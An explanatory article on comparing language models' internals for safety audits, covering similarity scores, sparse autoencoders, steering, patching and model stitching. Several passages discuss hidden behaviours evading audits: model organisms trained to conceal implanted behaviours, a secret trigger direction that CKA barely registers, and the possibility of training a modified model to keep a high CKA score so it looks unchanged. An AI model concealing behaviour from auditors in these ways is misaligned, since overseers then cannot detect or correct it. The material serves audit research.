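# Comparing what different AI models have learned through a common embedding space

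## Why models are compared, and what has to be compared

Interpretability research studies how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. In one branch of it, researchers run two or more models on the same inputs and compare the numbers each model computes on the way to its answer. This interests people who work on AI safety because companies rarely release a language model after only its first round of training. They train it further, to hold a conversation or refuse dangerous requests, and then need to know what the extra training did.

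*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) points out that standard evaluations, which test a model's answers, measure only the abilities and tendencies that their designers thought of. They can therefore miss an unexpected change between two versions of a model. Examining the models' internals might reveal it. But two networks can store the same knowledge in different coordinates, so a researcher has to bring their internals into a common space before comparing them meaningfully.

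### Layers and activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises each vector step by step. The numbers at a given layer, for a given input, are the model's activations at that layer, and each number belongs to one neuron or dimension. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, every layer adds its result to a running total called the residual stream, and later layers read from that total. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for each token in its vocabulary.

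To study a whole layer, researchers feed in N inputs and stack the resulting vectors into a matrix with a row for each input and a column for each of the layer's D neurons. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines the layer's representation as this N × D matrix. If two models receive the same inputs, each row refers to the same input in both matrices, but the columns need not correspond.

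### The same knowledge in different coordinates

Suppose two tiny networks each read one word and decide whether it names an animal and whether it names something that flies. Each has a middle layer of two neurons. Network A uses its first neuron for animals and its second for flying. Network B represents the same two features along directions rotated by 45 degrees from those in Network A.

| Word | Activations in A | Activations in B | Answer of both |
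|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | animal, does not fly |
| sparrow | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) | animal, flies |
| aeroplane | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) | no animal, flies |
| stone | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | no animal, does not fly |

Network A uses the values of its neurons directly as its answers. Network B computes "animal" as 0.71 times the first neuron plus 0.71 times the second, and "flies" as 0.71 times the second minus 0.71 times the first, which undoes the rotation. The two networks therefore always give the same outputs, but their individual neurons differ. B's first neuron is 0 for both "sparrow" and "stone", which A's first neuron separates completely. Subtracting A's vector for "sparrow" from B's gives (−1, 0.41), even though both networks have learned the same things. The distances between words are the same in both networks, so "dog" and "aeroplane" are 1.41 apart in each.

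*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains that if any invertible linear transformation is applied to a set of word vectors, and its inverse to the weights that come next, the resulting model behaves identically but has different coordinates. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point about a transformer's residual stream, which one could rotate, together with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour.

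This freedom has limits. If a layer applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, a rotation usually changes the result, although reordering the neurons does not. Even the residual stream is less symmetric in practice than in theory. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, report that some of its coordinates are special, and tentatively attribute this to Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales each dimension separately. A base model and its fine-tuned successor are also easier to compare than two unrelated models, because the successor starts from the base model's weights and therefore from its coordinates. How far it drifts from them has to be measured.

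### Concepts as directions

In network B, the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) stands for "animal", though no single neuron does. Many interpretability researchers suspect that large models encode most concepts as directions, a view called the linear representation hypothesis. The classic evidence comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives roughly "queen". Single neurons are a poor guide to concepts by comparison. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes one neuron in a small language model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

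Part of the reason may be that models represent far more concepts than they have dimensions. According to the superposition hypothesis, they do this by assigning concepts directions that are only nearly at right angles to each other. Elhage and colleagues tested the idea on toy networks that had to compress five synthetic concepts into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the concepts were present in most inputs, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each concept was rarely present, the network stored more than two, with some interference between them.

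*Math for AI safety* (2026) calculates the interference between five concept directions arranged as a regular pentagon, with neighbours 72 degrees apart. If two neighbouring concepts are both present at strength 1, reading one returns 1 + cos 72° = 1.31 instead of 1, which is tolerable. If the two concepts are 144 degrees apart, they interfere much more, and the reading drops to 0.19. The scheme therefore depends on few concepts being present at once.

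Superposition means that a researcher who wants to compare concepts must first find their directions. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns from the activations of the model under study. Its encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a long list of strengths $f_i(x)$, most of them zero. Its decoder rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum, $\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$, where $b$ is a constant vector. Each entry in the list is a feature, and $d_i$, its decoder vector, is the direction that the feature writes into the activations. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, training minimises the average of

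$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

over many activations. The left-hand term penalises poor reconstruction, the right-hand term penalises the use of many features at once, and λ sets the balance. The factor $\|d_i\|$, the length of the decoder vector, closes a loophole: without it, training could shrink the strengths, lengthen the decoder vectors to match, and escape the penalty for free.

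Templeton and colleagues trained such dictionaries, with up to 34 million features, on the middle layer of Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token. For 82% of the features sampled from the smallest dictionary, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature, so inspecting neurons would have missed most of what the SAE found. The dictionaries were still incomplete, accounting for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so comparing features may miss up to 35% of it. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary never fired in a sample of ten million tokens.

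A readable label on a feature is weaker evidence of what a model has learned than it seems. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, cites experiments with randomised models, which have learned nothing. In several settings, features from those models scored about as well as features from trained models on common measures of interpretability.

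### Steering and patching

Researchers use steering to test whether a direction affects what a model does. They add a feature's direction to the activations during a run, or remove it, and observe the output. When Templeton and colleagues held a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its maximum strength, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. Another feature responded to errors in code. Turning it up on correct code made the model predict an error message, while forcing it to a large negative value on faulty code made the model predict the output the code would have given without the bug.

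Patching replaces activations from one run with those from another. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two prompts: "The Eiffel Tower is in", which a model completes with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". The experimenter runs both, then runs the Colosseum prompt again with the activation at one layer and position replaced by the corresponding one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts to "Paris", the swapped activation was enough to produce that answer in the new context. If the answer doesn't change, the relevant information is elsewhere. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists other names for the technique, including causal tracing and interchange intervention.

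The donor run can also come from a different model. Patching then tests fairly directly whether a difference between the two models matters, provided that their coordinates match or the experimenter can translate between them.

A successful intervention shows how a direction can affect the output, but the unmodified model may work differently. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a 2024 case from Makelov and colleagues in which patching changed the answer by sending a signal through a pathway that is dormant in ordinary runs.

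### What each stage of training does

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a vast body of text, and picks up most of its language and knowledge. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Fine-tuning trains the same weights further on a smaller, more selective set of data. Supervised fine-tuning uses example answers for the model to imitate. Preference training uses pairs of answers with one marked as better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method of preference training, raises the likelihood of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Safety training is fine-tuning with a particular purpose, such as getting the model to refuse harmful requests. It can use either kind of data, or reinforcement learning, which trains the model using numerical scores for its own answers as rewards.

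None of these procedures shows what it changed inside the network. If a model stops explaining how to make a poison, the training may have damaged the knowledge, or it may have taught the model to refuse while the knowledge remains. The two models could give the same answers to ordinary prompts, but the one that still had the knowledge would pose a much greater risk if someone found a way around the refusal.

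### Three different questions

Comparisons of models set out to answer different questions, and an answer to one is easily mistaken for an answer to another.

A single score can summarise how similar two models are overall, and researchers have designed many such scores. A score alone gives little information about the models' behaviour because, as Klabunde and colleagues note, models with similar activations can produce different outputs, and models with different activations can produce the same outputs.

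To find which concepts models share, researchers have to compare individual neurons or features rather than whole layers. For instance, separately trained vision models consistently develop neurons that detect curves, which suggests that some features may be close to universal.

A safety auditor wants to know what changed between one model and the other, and whether the change matters for behaviour. The auditor cannot learn this from a high similarity score, because a model with one new hidden behaviour may be almost identical to its base model on nearly every input. A list of features is not enough either. Templeton and colleagues found features related to deception and power-seeking in Claude 3 Sonnet, but cautioned against reading too much into their existence, because a model can represent the concept of lying without lying.

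### Auditing a model by its differences

When a program is updated, programmers usually read the diff, a list of the lines that changed, instead of rereading the whole program. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) suggest that a safety review of a model might likewise concentrate on how it differs from a model already in use. As far as they know, the idea originated in 2018 with the Clarity team at OpenAI, whose members included Chris Olah, Gabriel Goh and Nick Cammarata.

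Hubinger (2019) published an early description of "model diffing" the next year in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, which presented his understanding of Olah's thinking. The term meant a systematic way to determine how models differ in their high-level concepts. The proposed use was to follow a single model through training so that an overseer could inspect how it was changing. The post also argued more broadly for auditing models before release, so that developers could discard a model that had learned the wrong thing and try again. According to the post, this would help as long as the model was not actively trying to deceive the tools.

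The 2024 notes from Anthropic, to which Olah contributed, tied the term "model diffing" to a specific method, the crosscoder, which learns one dictionary of features for several models. Its meaning has since broadened. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, still describe model diffing as the search for changes in internal representations, but Kempf and colleagues also include methods in which a language model describes differences in behaviour.

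Changes to a model are harder to review than changes to software. Unchanged lines of code are identical character for character, so a simple program can pick out the lines that changed. But fine-tuning may shift every weight slightly, and a list of shifted weights would be useless to a reviewer. An audit based on differences therefore depends on three premises.

1. Fine-tuning changes little compared with what it keeps. Lindsey and colleagues present this as a hope, encouraged by early results, that a fine-tuned model contains a small set of changes against a mostly unchanged background. If the hope fails, reading the diff is as much work as reading the model.
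2. A common space lines up whatever the two models share, so that anything left unmatched is a real difference. The (−1, 0.41) for "sparrow" shows how badly this can go without the right alignment. Feature dictionaries bring a problem of their own, because training may split one concept across several features or let a specialised feature absorb part of a broader one. A feature can then be silent while the information is still present.
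3. The difference found drives the changed behaviour. Fine-tuning may leave traces that have no effect on the outputs that worry anyone, and only an intervention such as steering or patching can tell those apart from the cause.

The experiments in the following sections test all three.

### Models with a known answer

Such tests need cases in which someone already knows what changed. In the Clarity team's "auditing game", for example, one researcher altered a network, perhaps so that it labelled any picture containing both dogs and cats as a rifle. A colleague then had to work out the alteration using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's errors.

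The present-day equivalent is the model organism, a model that researchers train to have a known behaviour, often a hidden one. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 of them for their benchmark *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty. They trained the models on either sample conversations that displayed the behaviour or invented documents that described it. Many of the models readily revealed their behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them again not to.

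How well results on model organisms carry over to ordinary models depends on how the organisms were made. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 published organisms with a hidden decision rule and found that their chat quality had fallen to 85.7% of the base model's. On a measure of how natural their written reasoning looked, they reached only 46.7%. Retraining with DPO recovered much of the loss. This damage can distort a test in either direction. Narrow training may make the implanted behaviour so obvious in the activations that a comparison with the base model finds it too easily. But a method that fails on a badly damaged organism might still work on an undamaged model. In a second collection of 19 organisms, those that kept more of the base model's general knowledge also showed their quirks more clearly in the logit lens, a technique that reads a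 middle layer's activations as tokens (the correlation was 0.76).

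## Scores for how similar two sets of activations are

The simplest way to compare two models is with a similarity score, a formula that compares one layer of each model and gives a single number. The formula uses the layers' activation matrices on the same N inputs, X for the first model and Y for the second, and does not require matching up neurons.

Each formula ignores some differences between X and Y, and which ones it ignores largely determines what the score can detect. In the formulas below, X and Y are centred, which means the researcher has subtracted each column's average from every entry in that column.

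### Four scores

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. As Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, recount, Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced it in 2008 to compare kinds of measurement that have no units in common. The researcher measures the distance between every pair of inputs, separately in each model, and then correlates the two lists of distances:

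$$\text{RSA}(X,Y)=\rho_s\big(d(x_i,x_j),\; d(y_i,y_j)\big)\quad\text{over all pairs } i<j$$

Here $x_i$ is the i-th row of X, $d$ is a distance and $\rho_s$ is Spearman's rank correlation, which uses only the order of the distances. With Euclidean distances, the RSA score doesn't change when either set of activations is rotated, reflected, uniformly rescaled or transformed in any other way that preserves this order.

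Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of the first model's neurons and a weighted sum of the second's that correlate as strongly as possible over the inputs. It then finds another such pair, uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and continues until it runs out of dimensions in the smaller model:

$$\rho_i=\max_{w_i,\,v_i}\ \text{corr}(Xw_i,\;Yv_i)$$

The CCA score is usually the mean of the correlations $\rho_i$, or of their squares. The weights can stretch and shear the space freely, so the score doesn't change when either set of activations is transformed by an invertible linear map. Two variants are meant to be less sensitive to noise. SVCCA first discards the principal components along which the activations vary little. PWCCA keeps them all but gives more weight in the mean to the correlations that account for more of the activations.

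Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is the most widely used of these scores in machine learning. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for comparing networks. Its linear version is

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Apart from a constant factor, the numerator adds up the squared covariances between every neuron in one model and every neuron in the other. The denominator puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1. CKA ignores rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling, but not unequal stretching.

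Orthogonal Procrustes distance rotates one cloud of points to fit the other as closely as possible and measures what is left over:

$$d(X,Y)=\min_{Q^\top Q=I}\|Y-XQ\|_F^2=\|X\|_F^2+\|Y\|_F^2-2\|X^\top Y\|_*$$

The last term uses the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. Researchers usually rescale X and Y to length 1 first, so the distance ranges from 0 (a perfect fit) to 2. With this rescaling, the distance doesn't change under the same transformations that leave CKA unchanged.

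A small example shows how much the four scores can disagree. Suppose the first model places four inputs at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the second places them at the same points rotated by a matrix R. Then $X^\top X$ and $Y^\top Y$ are both twice the identity matrix, and $Y^\top X$ is twice a rotation matrix, so CKA is 8 / (√8 × √8) = 1. Now suppose the second model halves the second axis instead of rotating the points, so that the last two move to (0, 0.5) and (0, −0.5). $Y^\top X$ then has 2 and 1 on its diagonal, $Y^\top Y$ has 2 and 0.5, and CKA is 5 / (√8 × √4.25) ≈ 0.86.

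| Score | Rotated copy | Second axis halved |
|---|---|---|
| RSA (Euclidean distance, Spearman) | 1 | 0 |
| CCA (mean correlation) | 1 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.86 |
| Procrustes distance (0 = identical) | 0 | 0.10 |

CCA undoes the halving, so it shows no difference. RSA drops to 0 because the halving makes one of the two longest distances the shortest, which is enough to remove the rank correlation when there are only six distances. The drop would usually be smaller with more points.

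### Why ignoring every linear map goes too far

CCA doesn't count an invertible linear map as a difference between two sets of activations. There is a good argument for this, because the next layer's weights can undo any such map, as they undid the rotation in network B.

Kornblith and colleagues proved that if a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, a similarity score that is unchanged by invertible linear maps gives the same result for any two representations of full rank. With two inputs and two neurons, for instance, a linear map can send two linearly independent activation vectors to any other linearly independent pair, so the score can't measure anything specific to the model. The condition is easy to meet in practice, since some layers of image networks have more neurons than the training set has examples.

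Kornblith and colleagues also argued that how much activations vary along a direction is informative. Gradient descent learns first along directions of large variance, and networks trained from different random starting weights develop similar large principal components. A score that ignores stretching cannot distinguish two networks that share these large components from two that share only tiny ones.

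Their main test used ten image classifiers with the same design but different starting weights. For each layer of one network, the most similar layer of another should be the one at the same depth. Linear CKA identified the right layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 1.4% and 10.6% for the two versions of CCA, at most 15.1% for SVCCA, and 11.1% for PWCCA. The gap was much smaller in transformers, where every score was reasonably accurate. The test shows that CKA captures the broad organisation of a network, but it gives little evidence about whether CKA detects small differences between nearly identical networks, such as a model before and after fine-tuning.

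### A new direction that hardly moves the score

Kornblith and colleagues rewrote CKA in a form that makes its weakness easy to see. Let $\lambda_i$ be the variance along a model's i-th principal component (up to a constant), and let the unit vector $u_i$ list where each input falls along that component. Then

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i^X\lambda_j^Y\,\langle u_i^X,u_j^Y\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i(\lambda_i^X)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j(\lambda_j^Y)^2}}$$

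Each match between components counts in proportion to the product of their variances, so components with little variance barely count.

Imagine a base model whose layer has 100 uncorrelated directions, each with variance 1. Fine-tuning keeps all of them and adds one new direction, which has strength 1 on one input in a thousand and is silent otherwise. This might be a response to a secret trigger phrase. The new direction's variance is about 0.001, and if it is uncorrelated with the others,

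$$\text{CKA}=\frac{100}{\sqrt{100}\,\sqrt{100+0.001^2}}\approx 1-0.000000005$$

The CKA score is within a hundred-millionth of 1. If the new direction fired ten times as strongly, CKA would still be 0.99995. Even with the trigger in half of all test inputs, CKA is 0.9997 at the original strength. A real fine-tuned model also drifts slightly in many harmless ways, which would hide a deviation this small.

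The other scores do little better at detecting the new direction. CCA is exactly 1, because all 100 of the base model's directions match perfectly and the new one isn't included in the average. The Procrustes distance is 0.00001, which is larger than CKA's deviation from 1 but still tiny. In RSA, only about 0.2% of the distances change, typically by about 0.25%. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves more generally that when linear CKA is close to 1, the Procrustes error after the best rescaling must also be small.

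All four scores also depend only on the activations at the chosen layer. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) proves this for RSA and SVCCA and treats it as a limitation they share with CKA. If fine-tuning changed only the later layers, comparing the model before and after fine-tuning at an earlier layer would give a perfect score, even if its answers had changed.

### Tests against known differences

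Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, proposed that a good score should respond to changes that affect what a network can do and not to changes that don't. In one test, they took the last layer of BERT, an early language model, and deleted its principal components, starting with the smallest. They counted a score as detecting the damage once the difference it measured exceeded the difference between two BERT models trained from different starting weights. They measured the damage itself by training a simple classifier on the remaining activations to tell positive from negative film reviews.

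| Score | Components deleted before detection | Classifier accuracy by then (80% at first) |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

Guessing would give 50%, so most of the useful information was gone before CKA passed the threshold. PWCCA did best on this test but failed the opposite one. It gave a larger distance between the seventh layers of two BERT models than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model, so random variation between training runs affected its score more than large differences in depth did.

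The experiment by Ding and colleagues that comes closest to an audit used 100 copies of one pretrained BERT model, each fine-tuned on the same task with a different random seed. The copies performed similarly on ordinary test sentences, but their accuracy on a set of deliberately misleading sentences ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. Scores computed only on the ordinary sentences correlated moderately with these differences in accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.57 for PWCCA, 0.55 for Procrustes distance and 0.46 for CKA. This is encouraging because it means that activations on harmless inputs can contain information about behaviour on unusual ones. But when the pretraining seeds varied as well, the correlations fell to between 0.20 and 0.24 on one stress test and to 0.12 or less on another.

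CKA can also fall sharply when nothing important has changed. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, compared a set of activations with a copy in which they had moved some of the points a distance $c$ in one direction. As $c$ grows, linear CKA approaches

$$\frac{r}{1-r}\cdot\frac{\|\text{mean of } S\|^2}{\text{mean of } \|x\|^2}\cdot\sqrt{D_{\text{eff}}}$$

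where S is the smaller of the two groups, $r$ is its share of the points and $D_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective number of dimensions. S can be a single point. With 10,000 inputs, an outlier of average length and 100 effective dimensions, the limit is about 0.001, even though 9,999 of the points are in the same place in both sets. The invented fine-tuned model above shows the same effect. If its rare direction fired at strength 100, CKA would fall to about 0.71. The score depends on how much variance a change adds, which may have little to do with how much the change matters.

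Davari and colleagues then showed that they could set CKA almost at will. They retrained an image classifier to keep its outputs while matching a chosen pattern of CKA values between its layers. The original network was 85.9% accurate, compared with 85.5% for a version with CKA raised between all layers and 85.4% for one with CKA lowered. They also produced networks whose tables of CKA values formed pictures of a carrot and a Christmas tree. They did not want to discredit CKA altogether, since such distortions may not arise in many applications, but they urged particular caution when nobody knows how a model was produced, as with many models downloaded from the internet. This is a serious concern for safety audits, because a developer who wanted a modified model to look unchanged could in principle train it for a high CKA score.

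CKA and Procrustes distance do reasonably well in less adversarial conditions. Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, compared 19 vision models in pairs, on 20 datasets. They trained a linear classifier on each model's activations, measured how closely the classifiers' predictions and mistakes agreed, and correlated this agreement with each of eight similarity scores. The average correlation was 0.70 for Procrustes distance, 0.66 for linear CKA, 0.53 for RSA, 0.30 for linear predictivity (which predicts one model's activations from the other's with a linear map) and 0.22 for CCA. However, the set included untrained networks, which behave very differently from trained ones, and Bo and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only coarse distinctions of this kind, so a score that does well on their test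 can still miss smaller differences, such as the effects of a week of safety training.

The broadest benchmark so far, *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), ran 24 scores through six tests on 14 network designs and found no overall winner. CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for vision models and eleventh for networks that process graphs. In one test, the researchers planted artificial cues in the training data that gave away the right answer, more reliably for some groups of models than for others, and checked whether each score could tell the groups apart. On an image classifier, CKA separated them perfectly (1.00). On BERT models fine-tuned to classify film reviews, it reached only 0.38, despite ranking first for language models overall. The best scores on those models, which compare each input's nearest neighbours in the two models, reached 0.64.

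### Attempts at repair

Much of the recent work tries to prevent high scores for activations that are unrelated. For two independent sets of Gaussian noise, each with D neurons and N inputs, linear CKA is roughly D / (N + D), which is about 0.5 with 1,000 neurons and 1,000 inputs. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) shows that ordinary CKA is unreliable when neurons outnumber inputs, and recommends a debiased version. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports the same problem in language models, where adding noise or shuffling the inputs raised ordinary CKA but not the debiased version. According to *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025), the usual correction is still biased when researchers can record only some of the neurons.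 This is a bigger concern for brains than for language models, whose activations researchers can read in full.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) propose a more general correction in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They shuffle the rows of one matrix many times, so that inputs no longer correspond, and recompute the score each time to see what scores arise by chance. They set the calibrated score to zero if the real score falls below a high percentile of the shuffled ones, and otherwise rescale it so that the maximum is still 1. If a researcher searches all pairs of layers and reports the best match, the shuffled runs include the same search, because deeper models have more pairs that could produce a high score by chance. After calibration, much of the earlier evidence that larger models converge on the same representation disappeared, but agreement about which inputs are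 near neighbours remained.

Comparing nearest neighbours can also avoid the problem with outliers. *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment* (Islam, Liu and Sarkar, 2025) replaces CKA's table of all pairwise similarities with one that covers only each input's nearest neighbours. Moving two clusters further apart lowered ordinary CKA, but the new score stayed high. The new score had the best average rank on ReSi's vision tests, but CKA did better on the language tests.

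None of these repairs was designed to detect a rare new direction. Debiasing and calibration guard against false similarity, but a fine-tuned model really is similar to its base model, and the risk is missing a difference between them. A neighbour score still averages over inputs, so if one input in a thousand acquired entirely new neighbours, the change in that input's overlap would lower the average by only 0.001.

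The choice of inputs may matter more than the choice of formula. Khaous and Wisniewski tested this with vowels, whose acoustic arrangement researchers can measure from recordings without using the models being compared. Across 15 languages, trained speech models reproduced this arrangement better than simple spectral features did, by 0.0545 on the study's RSA scale. Changing which vowels were compared, while keeping their number fixed, moved the result by 0.146 on average, more than two and a half times that advantage. Changing the number of vowels had no measurable effect. An auditor picking prompts faces a similar choice, usually without an independent standard to check the result against.

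### Steady activations and shifting features

Comparing features might reveal any small changes that whole-layer scores hide, and *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, May 2026) appears to show this. Chopra started from Gemma 3 1B IT, a small Google model with 26 layers that had already been trained to follow instructions, and fine-tuned four copies, updating all the weights. One copy received 2,000 examples of logical inference between sentences (MultiNLI), another 2,000 of school mathematics (GSM8K), and a third 2,000 of refusals of harmful requests (WildJailbreak). The fourth received 50 examples of calling software tools.

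Chopra measured change with cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between a token's activation vectors before and after fine-tuning, averaged over tokens. Unlike CKA, this compares the vectors coordinate by coordinate, which makes sense only because the fine-tuned copies inherit the original model's coordinates. He also passed both sets of activations through sparse autoencoders that Google had trained on the original model, and compared the resulting feature strengths the same way. The table gives the final values, using the largest autoencoder, which has about 262,000 features.

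| Fine-tuning task | Layer | Similarity of activations | Similarity of features |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 7 | 0.996 | 0.874 |
| | 13 | 0.992 | 0.830 |
| | 22 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| GSM8K | 7 | 0.996 | 0.894 |
| | 13 | 0.993 | 0.909 |
| | 22 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| WildJailbreak | 7 | 0.998 | 0.898 |
| | 13 | 0.996 | 0.883 |
| | 22 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 7 | 0.999 | 0.949 |
| | 13 | 0.995 | 0.957 |
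| | 22 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

The gap between the last two columns also appeared with dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features. Chopra concludes that the activations seem stable even though their meaning shifts substantially.

He then looked for the features responsible. For each task he subtracted the original activations from the new ones and extracted the main directions of change. At layer 7 a single direction accounted for 68% to 89% of the variance in the change, depending on the task, while at layer 22 the largest accounted for only 17% to 33%. He nudged the original activations along each direction, recorded which features switched on or off, and had a language model sort the most affected ones into categories such as code, reasoning and safety. After the MultiNLI training, which involved no programming, four of the ten features sampled at layer 22 were for code.

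The most interesting claim for safety is that refusal training acts unusually early in the network. Chopra counts 30 disrupted features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22 after training on WildJailbreak, while no other task disrupted more features at layer 7 than at layer 22. But these counts follow from his procedure, which took the ten most affected features for each direction that stood out statistically. WildJailbreak had three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22, so the claim rests on a difference of two directions in a single model. The similarities in the table are evidence against it, since refusal training changed both the activations and the features most at layer 22.

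The main finding also has less dramatic explanations. A cosine of 0.96 still means an angle of 16 degrees, and the new vector's component at right angles to the old one is 28% of its length. Raw cosines can also hide large changes if all activations share a large constant part. Suppose every vector has a shared component of length 10 and a component of length 2 that distinguishes one token from another. Fine-tuning could replace the second component with a completely unrelated one, and the cosine would still be 100/104, or 0.96. The autoencoder subtracts a constant vector before computing its features, so it may remove much of the shared part. That subtraction alone could explain some of the gap between the two columns.

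The dictionary itself is another possible cause. Chopra argues that because the autoencoder stays frozen, any change in its output must reflect a genuine change in the model. The activations must have changed, but the model may still be using the same concepts. The autoencoder was trained on the original model's activations, so if fine-tuning moves them somewhere the dictionary represents poorly, it may produce a different list of features for the same concept. These autoencoders also set any feature below a threshold to zero, so even a small, meaningless shift can switch features on or off. Chopra notes earlier evidence that autoencoders can reconstruct activations poorly after fine-tuning, but he does not report the reconstruction error on his own fine-tuned models.

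At layer 22, training on tool calling moved the activations slightly further than refusal training did (similarity of 0.976 against 0.980) but changed the features much less (0.873 against 0.707). The size of the shift in activations therefore cannot fully explain how much the features changed, and its direction may matter. But Chopra measured each task on its own test examples, only 13 of them for tool calling, so the difference might also come from the texts.

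Two controls would help separate the explanations. The first is to add random noise of the same size to the original activations and see how far the feature similarity falls. If it also fell to 0.56, the MultiNLI result would be little evidence about fine-tuning in particular. The second is to measure how well the old dictionary reconstructs the new activations. If the reconstruction is poor, the comparison needs a dictionary that fits both models, which crosscoders are designed to learn.

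## Translating one model's activations into another's

A researcher can try to translate one model's activations into the other's coordinates instead of training a new dictionary for both models. This requires a map, a function that takes one model's activation vector for an input and predicts the other model's vector for the same input. The map's error can be measured separately for each input, whereas a similarity score averages over all inputs. The map can also convert a feature or a steering vector from one model for use in the other.

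### Maps fitted on paired inputs

The usual method is to run both models on the same N inputs and choose the matrix W and constant vector b that minimise the squared error:

$$\min_{W,\,b}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}\|x_iW+b-y_i\|^2$$

If X and Y are centred and $X^\top X$ is invertible, the least-squares solution is $W=(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top Y$. A stricter version requires W to be orthogonal, so it can rotate and reflect the activations but not stretch them. The best orthogonal map comes from the singular value decomposition $X^\top Y=USV^\top$, which gives $W=UV^\top$. The Procrustes distance uses this same map.

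For the toy networks A and B, the words "dog" and "aeroplane" are enough to find the map (with b = 0). The rows of W are B's vectors for the two words, (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Applying W to A's vector for "sparrow", (1, 1), gives B's vector, (0, 1.41), so the misleading difference of (−1, 0.41) disappears.

A good fit can also result from using too few inputs. As with CCA, the map can then reproduce even an unrelated network's activations exactly, so only the error on inputs not used to fit the map is informative. An orthogonal map has about half as many free parameters as an unrestricted linear map, but it will leave errors if one model stretches a direction that the other compresses.

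### Stitching two networks together

A low error doesn't guarantee that the second model can use the translated vectors. Model stitching tests this by running the first k layers of a network f, passing the result through a small fitted layer s, and feeding it to the layers of a network g after layer ℓ:

$$F=g_{>\ell}\circ s\circ f_{\le k}$$

If the combined network performs about as well as g, researchers call the two compatible at those layers. Lenc and Vedaldi introduced the technique in 2015. According to *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), the pair stitched a network trained to recognise objects to one trained to recognise places with little loss of performance, and found that early layers were more interchangeable than late ones.

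The two main ways to fit the stitch are direct matching, which minimises the squared error between activations, and task training, which trains the stitch so that the combined network gives the right answers on the final task. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) compares the two. Task training seems closer to what matters, but the stitch can learn to do part of the task itself instead of only translating activations. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) reports that task-trained stitches perform well yet fail basic checks, such as identifying which layers of two networks correspond, and recommends direct matching as a compromise.

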